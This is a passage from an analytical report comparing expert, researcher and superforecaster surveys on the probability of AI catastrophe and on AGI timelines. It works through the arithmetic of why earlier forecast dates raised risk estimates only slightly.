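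Another set of 2026 estimates looks far more alarming. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw about a 20% risk that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do enough harm to kill millions of people. The figure comes from *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the study of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. LEAP's experts, by comparison, saw a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030.

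Most of this difference comes from the threshold for a catastrophe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* sets a much lower one, so financial losses or damage to democracy or privacy can qualify without any deaths. The study also reports means instead of medians, and assumes that organisations add no new safeguards specific to AI.

The researchers used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. They ran three rounds in late 2025. IDM, an Australian trade publication, reports that for each of 24 kinds of risk, participants divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic.

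That format may have raised the estimates. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of a harm event by 2050 and, if one occurred, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031, which implies about a 15% chance by 2031. MIT's experts gave a higher chance to a single kind of risk, even though 50 deaths are enough for LEAP's harm event and the financial threshold is the same. Harm to democracy or privacy could explain part of the difference. But people who see five boxes may also feel that they should assign some probability to each. Even when MIT's experts assumed cost-effective safeguards, they gave each of the 24 risks, which range from weapons to loss of privacy, more than a 5% chance of catastrophe.

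One event could belong to several categories, so the 24 estimates can't be added together, and the study gives no overall probability of catastrophe. It also has no earlier round for comparison. It is most useful for showing which risks experts consider worst. Even with safeguards, the estimates for five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

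### Since the Hugging Face attack

LEAP's medians predate the attack, so they can't show how forecasters reacted to it. Asking the same panel again would be the best test. The group surveys published since the attack are small and used different questions.

The best documented of them is by Cybernews, an online publication about cybersecurity, and is almost certainly the researcher survey that Sandle reported in November. In the Cybernews survey, 39.2% wanted to slow work on the most advanced AI and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, a total of 54.9%, which fits the "more than half" in his article. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* says that 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI took part online between 1 and 9 October.

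More than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 51% gave extinction or disempowerment at least that chance. The difference doesn't show that researchers became calmer after the attack, because the two surveys asked different questions and recruited people differently, and with 103 respondents, sampling error alone can move such a share by ten points in either direction. But the Cybernews result doesn't support the idea that the summer's incidents caused a large rise in researchers' estimates.

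Two other Cybernews figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities, as was the 36% of NLP researchers in 2022. Nearly two-thirds of respondents found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 9.7% expected AI's long-run effect to be extremely negative. The 9.7% is the share who thought such an outcome the most likely one, whereas the similar 9% from AI Impacts' value question in 2023 is the mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome.

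The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet used a question much closer to AI Impacts' wording. It asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports no median. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg gave the highest answers, between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said nobody knew enough to estimate it. If all 50 had given a number, those three professors would have added about four points to the mean and hardly affected the median. Any average would also leave out the people who declined to answer, who most doubt that the question can be answered.

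Much of the stronger alarm in November came from prominent individuals. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes several who expected extreme dangers within months or a few years, and traces much of the alarm to a METR report of 5 November. METR's researchers concluded that AI development at Anthropic was already about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. Cybernews finished its survey almost a month before the report came out, so its respondents could not have taken it into account.

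## Why forecast dates for advanced AI moved more than catastrophe estimates

Between the summer of 2022 and December 2024, machine learning researchers brought forward their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 18 years, from 2060 to 2042. Over the same period, their mean probability of extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" rose only from 15.7% to 18.3%. Although advanced machines are the main reason people expect a disaster, someone who already expected them this century has little reason to raise their risk estimate when the forecast date moves closer, unless they think an early arrival is more dangerous.

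### The dates and their definitions

The table shows the year by which each group gave its milestone an even chance of arriving. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

| Milestone and group | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts surveys | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 | – |
| Full automation of labour, AI Impacts surveys | – | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 | – |
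| AGI, weaker definition, Metaculus | – | 2028 | – | – | 2028 |
| AGI, stronger definition, Metaculus | – | 2040 | – | – | 2032 |
| "Advanced AI", XPT superforecasters | – | 2060 | – | – | – |
| "Advanced AI", XPT AI experts | – | 2046 | – | – | – |
| AGI, LEAP superforecasters | – | – | – | – | 2047 |
| AGI, LEAP experts | – | – | – | – | 2050 |

(The LEAP dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. AI Impacts first published the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059 and later corrected it slightly.)

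A forecast date can stay almost the same while the wait gets shorter, because time passes between surveys. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports a wait of 37 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), down from 45 in 2016. Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only about two years earlier. By December 2024, the wait was down to 18 years, according to Portfolio.

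AI Impacts calculates these dates by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reaches 50%. Any respondent can therefore move the date a little, which isn't true of a median risk estimate. Comparing the dates with mean risk estimates is fairer, though the mean also rose only slightly.

A shift in years can also sound larger than the change in belief behind it. In 2022, researchers' average forecast put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2029 and 50% by 2060. If the chance rose steadily between those years, it was about 33% by 2047. A year later, the average forecast for 2047 was 50%. The 13-year shift therefore corresponds to a rise of about 17 percentage points in the chance of HLMI by that date.

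Researchers' dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, respondents who named the year for a given probability put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while those who gave the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weight the two formats equally, so this difference shouldn't create a false trend. Even the 34-year estimate was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years, which is good evidence that expectations really had moved.

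Forecast dates for "full automation of labour" are much later than those for HLMI, by 69 years in 2023, although the two sound alike. Full automation requires machines to outdo people at every occupation, while HLMI requires them to do so at every task. Sarma and colleagues report this gap but define HLMI more weakly, as machines able to do most professions as well as a typical person, which makes the gap look less strange than it is. Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the gap. For example, only people answering about HLMI were told to assume no major disruption to science, and only people answering about full automation had just considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Adamczewski recommends combining the two sets of answers and is moderately confident that this is an improvement.

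Metaculus forecasters changed their dates even more than researchers did. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that their average forecast fell from 50 years away to five within four years. That would put AGI at around 2030. In July 2026 Metaculus showed October 2032 for its stronger definition, which suggests that the forecast has since moved slightly later. The date for the weaker definition was August 2028 that month, the same year as in October 2022. The site's changing membership complicates both comparisons. 80,000 Hours also criticises the stronger definition as too strict, because it requires robotics, which lags behind other AI, and too loose, because it does not require long projects or new scientific ideas. A system could therefore meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

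To count as "advanced AI" in the XPT, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game in 100 hours of play. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* places this between the two Metaculus definitions in difficulty, whereas 80,000 Hours treats the definitions as the same. On 31 October 2022, the superforecasters' date for the XPT definition was 2060, while Metaculus users expected the harder of their two definitions to be met by 2040. The superforecasters' timeline was therefore at least 20 years later than that of Metaculus users.

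LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median answer was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. If this does happen, the median expert gives a 50% chance that it will happen by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065.

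Someone with exactly those beliefs would give AGI a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050 and a 50% chance only by around 2057. The experts' date is therefore about 15 years later than the researchers' 2042 for HLMI, even though HLMI includes physical work and should be harder to achieve. Different people answered different questions, so the gap is weak evidence about whether forecasts have moved back since 2024.

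### What an earlier date adds to the risk

Suppose a person gives advanced AI an 85% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it does arrive, sees a 6% chance that it will cause a catastrophe by then. Leaving aside disasters from weaker systems, the total risk is 5.1%. The person then decides that AI is progressing faster than expected and raises the chance of arrival to 92%:

$$0.85 \times 0.06 = 5.1\%, \qquad 0.92 \times 0.06 \approx 5.5\%$$

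The year by which a forecaster gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving could move decades earlier with little change in their estimate of the total risk of catastrophe by 2100. The total hardly changes because most of the probability that moves to earlier years was already before 2100. To double it, the forecaster would also have to raise their estimate from 6% to about 11% for the risk of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives.

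The same calculation applies to LEAP's experts, whose median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 5%. If a catastrophe requires AGI, and AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, the risk given arrival is 6.25%. If the experts became certain that AGI would arrive by then, their estimate would therefore rise to 6.25% at most, unless they also changed their view of how dangerous AGI would be.

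Even this small effect should be absent for most respondents to AI Impacts' disempowerment question, because most versions of the question have no deadline. A researcher who is sure that HLMI will exist eventually has no reason to give a higher answer just because the expected date has moved from 2060 to 2042.

When forecasters expect advanced AI sooner, their catastrophe estimates should rise by a larger factor for near deadlines than for distant ones. If the chance of advanced AI by 2035 goes from 10% to 40%, and the risk of catastrophe by 2035 given its arrival stays at 1%, the overall risk by that year quadruples from 0.1% to 0.4%. Superforecasters' medians fit this pattern. Between 2022 and 2026, their estimate for an AI catastrophe rose tenfold for 2030, by about a fifth for 2050 and by about an eighth for 2100.

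Dividing their catastrophe estimates by their arrival estimates gives a rough figure for how dangerous they think advanced AI would be:

| Deadline | AGI, 2022 | AGI, 2026 | AI catastrophe, 2022 | AI catastrophe, 2026 | Implied risk given AGI, 2022 | Implied risk given AGI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 20.5% | 40–45% | 0.73% | 0.88% | 3.6% | About 2% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 80% | 2.13% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.0% |

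(The 2022 figures for AGI are forecasts that Nick Bostrom would affirm its existence, and come from only about 30 superforecasters. The 40–45% assumes that superforecasters' dates were spread out about as much as experts'.)

For 2100, the implied danger from AGI, if it arrives, hardly changed, so the slightly higher chance of arrival could account for about half of the small rise in the catastrophe estimate. For 2050, the chance of arrival roughly doubled, which should have raised the risk from 0.73% to about 1.5% if nothing else had changed, but it rose only to 0.88%. Either superforecasters had become less worried about AGI that arrives by mid-century, or they thought LEAP's panel would accept a less powerful system as AGI than Bostrom would.

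The Metaculus forecasts are an exception to the general pattern. The skill-weighted catastrophe estimate doubled between June 2022 and September 2023, and earlier expected arrival cannot explain most of that increase. In October 2022, the site's users already gave even odds of AGI by 2040 on the stronger definition, so the chance of arrival by 2100 had little room to double. Forecasters must have come to see advanced AI as more dangerous, or the group of forecasters must have changed.

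### When arrival itself is in doubt

The calculation is different for people who think advanced AI may not come this century. In a survey after the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI systems that are cheap and can fully replace human labour, or that transform the world to a similar degree. Superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, and the AI experts gave it 20%. The same superforecasters had forecast that "advanced AI" would arrive in 2060.

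The survey also asked how likely human extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, more than four times the 0.225% the same people had given for extinction caused by AI in the tournament. The AI experts' median was 6%, compared with 2% in the tournament. For extinction by 2200, the figures were 3% and 7%.

If one treats the superforecasters' medians as a single person's beliefs, the AGI scenario contributes 0.13% of the total (13% of 1%). The remaining 0.095% has to come from the 87% of cases without AGI by 2070, where the risk is then about 0.11%. Raising the chance of AGI by 2070 from 13% to 50% gives

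$$0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 0.11\% \approx 0.56\%$$

The new estimate is two and a half times the original. News of faster AI progress should therefore raise such a sceptic's risk estimate by a large factor, although the increase would be only a third of a percentage point.

Part of the quadrupling may come from a difference in wording. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI. For the later question, forecasters read a description of AGI's arrival and then gave the probability of "human extinction", with no cause named. In the tournament, superforecasters had also put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%. If they read the later question as covering every cause, the assumption that AGI had arrived might not have raised their estimate at all.

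### If rapid progress became likelier

LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one should therefore raise the overall estimate by 0.8 points. Shifting the same amount from the moderate scenario to the rapid one would add less, since the moderate scenario's risk presumably lies between the other two.

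In 2025, the average expert expected 28% of the panel to judge in 2030 that progress had been slow. That share can serve as a rough probability of slow progress. If experts ruled out slow progress and moved all 28 percentage points to the rapid scenario, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 5% to about 7.2%. It would double to 10% only if they were certain that progress would be rapid.

A change from 5% to 7.2% is larger than arrival dates alone would cause, because the scenarios also affect how dangerous people think AI will be. Even a change of that size could be hidden when people round their answers.

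These calculations treat group medians as though one person held them all, but medians need not be consistent with each other. One person's total risk must equal the average of the risks in each scenario, weighted by how likely each scenario is. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the experts' medians for 2100 would imply a 37.5% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Their medians for 2050 (1% under slow progress, 2% overall and 5% under rapid progress) would imply 25%, and one person can't hold both views. The missing moderate scenario could explain the mismatch, but so could the use of medians alone.

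Suppose three people hold these beliefs:

| Person | Chance of advanced AI | Risk if it arrives | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Ben | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Cal | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Median | 80% | 20% | 2% |

Each person's own estimates are consistent, but multiplying the median chance of arrival by the median risk if advanced AI arrives gives 16%, eight times the median total. If Ben became certain that advanced AI was coming, his total would rise to 1% and the group's median would stay at 2%. If Ana became certain instead, her total and the median would both rise to 20%. How much earlier forecast dates should change a group's risk estimate therefore depends on who changes their mind about arrival. An analyst needs each person's estimates of both arrival and risk to work this out.

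### Whether an early arrival seems more dangerous

If the earlier arrival of advanced AI leaves less time to prepare, as LEAP's panelists argued, it should also raise the risk of catastrophe once it arrives. The panelists' higher estimates for the rapid-progress scenario are the best evidence that people believe this. However, the same panelists answered for both scenarios, which may have encouraged them to give different answers.

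In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did, and their median estimate of the probability of disempowerment was higher. This is some evidence that people who expect HLMI sooner also see more risk, but the two groups may differ in many other ways that affect how they answer questions about risk.

However, researchers who took the survey in both 2016 and 2019 did not seem to see advanced AI as much safer when they expected it later. Zhang and colleagues report that this group's forecast date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but their outlook on its long-run effects hardly changed. The group was small, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. Still, this is the only published case in which the same researchers revised a date by more than a decade and also answered the question about long-run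 effects again.

### What could have offset the earlier dates

Researchers may have come to see AI as easier to control. ChatGPT usually does roughly what users ask, which might reassure someone who had imagined a machine pursuing a badly specified goal. Fewer researchers in 2023 than in 2022 called that problem one of the most important in the field, while their forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer. But the mean answer to the "inability to control" question barely fell, and AI Impacts didn't ask whether language models had changed anyone's view.

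Only a small change of opinion would have been needed. In the example where the chance of arrival rises from 85% to 92%, the total risk stays about the same if the risk given arrival falls from 6% to about 5.5%. No survey so far could detect such a small change, so this explanation is plausible but nearly impossible to test with the published data.

People may also expect governments to step in. LEAP's median expert put the chance of a government restricting an AI release at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panelists who expected early action cited new European powers due to take effect in August 2026 and Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model. They took that decision as a sign that dangerous abilities had already arrived. The same event can therefore make both harm and regulation seem more likely, with little effect on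 the overall estimate of catastrophe.

LEAP has asked this question only once, so its results can't yet show whether expectations of regulation rose as forecast dates for AGI moved earlier. The best evidence that they did still comes from the few worried participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration who gave this reason for lowering their estimates.

Rounding probably hides some of the remaining change. A researcher whose estimate goes from 5.1% to 5.5% will type 5% both times. Rounding has less effect on the averaged curves behind AI Impacts' dates.

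### How much thought people give each question

Respondents might also revise their dates more readily because they think about them more. AI companies release new models every few months, and forecasters can check their expectations against test results. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of the year, leading models would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that an early version of Mythos had reached three hours and six minutes. Results like this can prompt people to reconsider when AGI will arrive, but there is no regular test of whether it would kill 10% of humanity.

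However, answers about dates don't show much sign of careful thought either. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, took the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation as a sign that researchers were choosing not to think hard about the future. Taken literally, the two dates imply that machines would do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two generations before full automation became possible. Grace and colleagues' explanations based on wording could account for part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

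Researchers' dates for particular abilities also moved far less than their date for HLMI. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 repeated milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, became only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 became later. HLMI should require all of these abilities, yet its date moved by 13 years. Some of the difference arose because most of the milestones were already less than ten years away and had less room to move. But the 13-year shift may also have come more from a general impression that AI was speeding up than from a detailed reassessment of what remained to be done.

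XPT participants had spent months on such questions, but their answers were also inconsistent. In the survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arising by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within the next 50 years. The AI experts gave a 15% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 5% chance that this would happen by 2100.
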